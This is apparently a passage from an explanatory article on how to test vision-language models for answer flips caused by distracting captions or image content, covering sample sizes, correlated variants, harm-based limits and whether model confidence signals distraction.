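Rarer failures take more trials to detect. The table shows roughly how many trials it takes to establish each bound, depending on how many flips occur.

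| 95% upper bound | No flips | One flip | Two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |

A small test also rejects many good systems. If the limit is 1% and a system's true flip rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a flip. Allowing two flips in 630 trials raises its chance of passing to 39%. The developer has to fix the number of trials and the number of allowed flips beforehand, because someone who keeps adding trials until the system passes will eventually approve a bad one.

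By this standard, some published results are very imprecise. In Zhou and colleagues' test, misleading captions flipped 5 of 55 answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash (95% interval about 4% to 20%) and 7 of 60 from Claude Sonnet 5 (6% to 22%), so the test can't show which model is easier to distract. Even the result of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, if the scenarios were independent and typical of the attacks users will face.

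### Repeated variants are not independent

A developer could also reach 300 trials by adding ten different distractors to each of 30 photographs. But if a photograph is so clear that no distractor matters, all ten trials succeed for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all ten variants of a photograph always succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%.

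For cases in between, a common approximation is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of variants per photograph, and *ρ* measures how strongly their outcomes agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With ten variants and a *ρ* of 0.3, the 300 trials give about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the bound is 3.6%. Rotations of the answer options, repeated runs and several photographs from one user create the same problem.

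Kang and colleagues handle this by averaging up to three random variants of each original item, instead of treating the thousands of altered versions as separate items. They then estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the 273 originals and recalculating the result each time. Bootstrapping fails when there are no flips, because every new sample will have none either. The developer should then use the formula for zero flips, with the number of originals as *n*.

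Many independent trials are not enough if the questions are too easy. On Zhou and colleagues' easy caption questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no flips in more than 1,300 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on its flip rate for those questions. But on the harder reading questions, its flip rate was 0.7%.

### Setting the limit

The acceptable flip rate depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do. Suppose an app answers 10,000 questions about medicine doses each month, with 95% clean accuracy and distractors in 30% of its inputs. A flip rate of 1% would produce about 29 extra wrong answers a month, and a rate of 0.1% about three. A 1% flip rate might be acceptable in an app that suggests captions for holiday photographs, where users can see and correct mistakes.

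Agents need a stricter limit on errors per step because they take many steps per task. Showing that distraction causes errors in no more than one step in 2,000 would take about 6,000 independent trials with no such error. A developer who can't run that many can require the user to confirm payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

A test should set a separate limit on refusals. Otherwise, a system could avoid wrong answers and pass by refusing every cluttered picture.

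### Does confidence reveal distraction?

After release, a product could withhold answers when the model's confidence is low. This would help if wrong answers caused by irrelevant content came with low confidence, but the evidence for that is mixed.

The most encouraging warning sign, found by Zhou and colleagues, is a small gap between the scores of the model's two leading options on clean input. Answers that flipped once a distracting caption was added tended to have a smaller gap beforehand. But a product that could obtain the input without the caption could simply use that input to answer. A detector that read the model's internal state with the caption present did worse. Given one flipped answer and one unaffected answer, it ranked the flipped one as riskier 65% to 85% of the time, compared with 87% to 92% for the gap.

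Even a good detector raises many false alarms when distractors rarely change a model's answers. Suppose distractors make 26 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a detector flags 80% of those answers but also 20% of the unaffected ones. It would flag about 21 of the wrong answers and 195 unaffected ones.

A model's stated confidence may be even less useful. Kang and colleagues asked four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence. On clean input, the models gave an average of 17% of their wrong answers with high confidence. When text, images and audio were all damaged, the share rose to 32%. Damaged input is different from irrelevant content, but the result suggests that a confidence threshold chosen on clean inputs could let through more errors on messy ones.

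*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning that precedes it. In 64% to 73% of comparisons, changing parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning trace barely moved its confidence in what it had seen. Training meant to improve the model's confidence ratings raised that share to between 70% and 79%. Stated confidence may therefore give little warning when a distractor misleads the reasoning.

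A more direct approach is to disturb the input and check whether the answer stays the same. *CaliDist* (2026) does this for text-only models, using distractors built from the answer options the model didn't choose. It then rescales the model's original confidence according to how often the answer changes and how far the confidence shifts. This can reveal cases where the answer stays the same but the model's confidence drops sharply.

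A VLM product could run a similar check on a random sample of live inputs by covering apparently irrelevant areas and repeating the question. Each check requires at least one extra run, and if the answer changes, either answer could be the right one, since the covered area may have held the evidence. A person would have to review the disagreements, and cases where irrelevant content did change the answer could be added to the next acceptance test.
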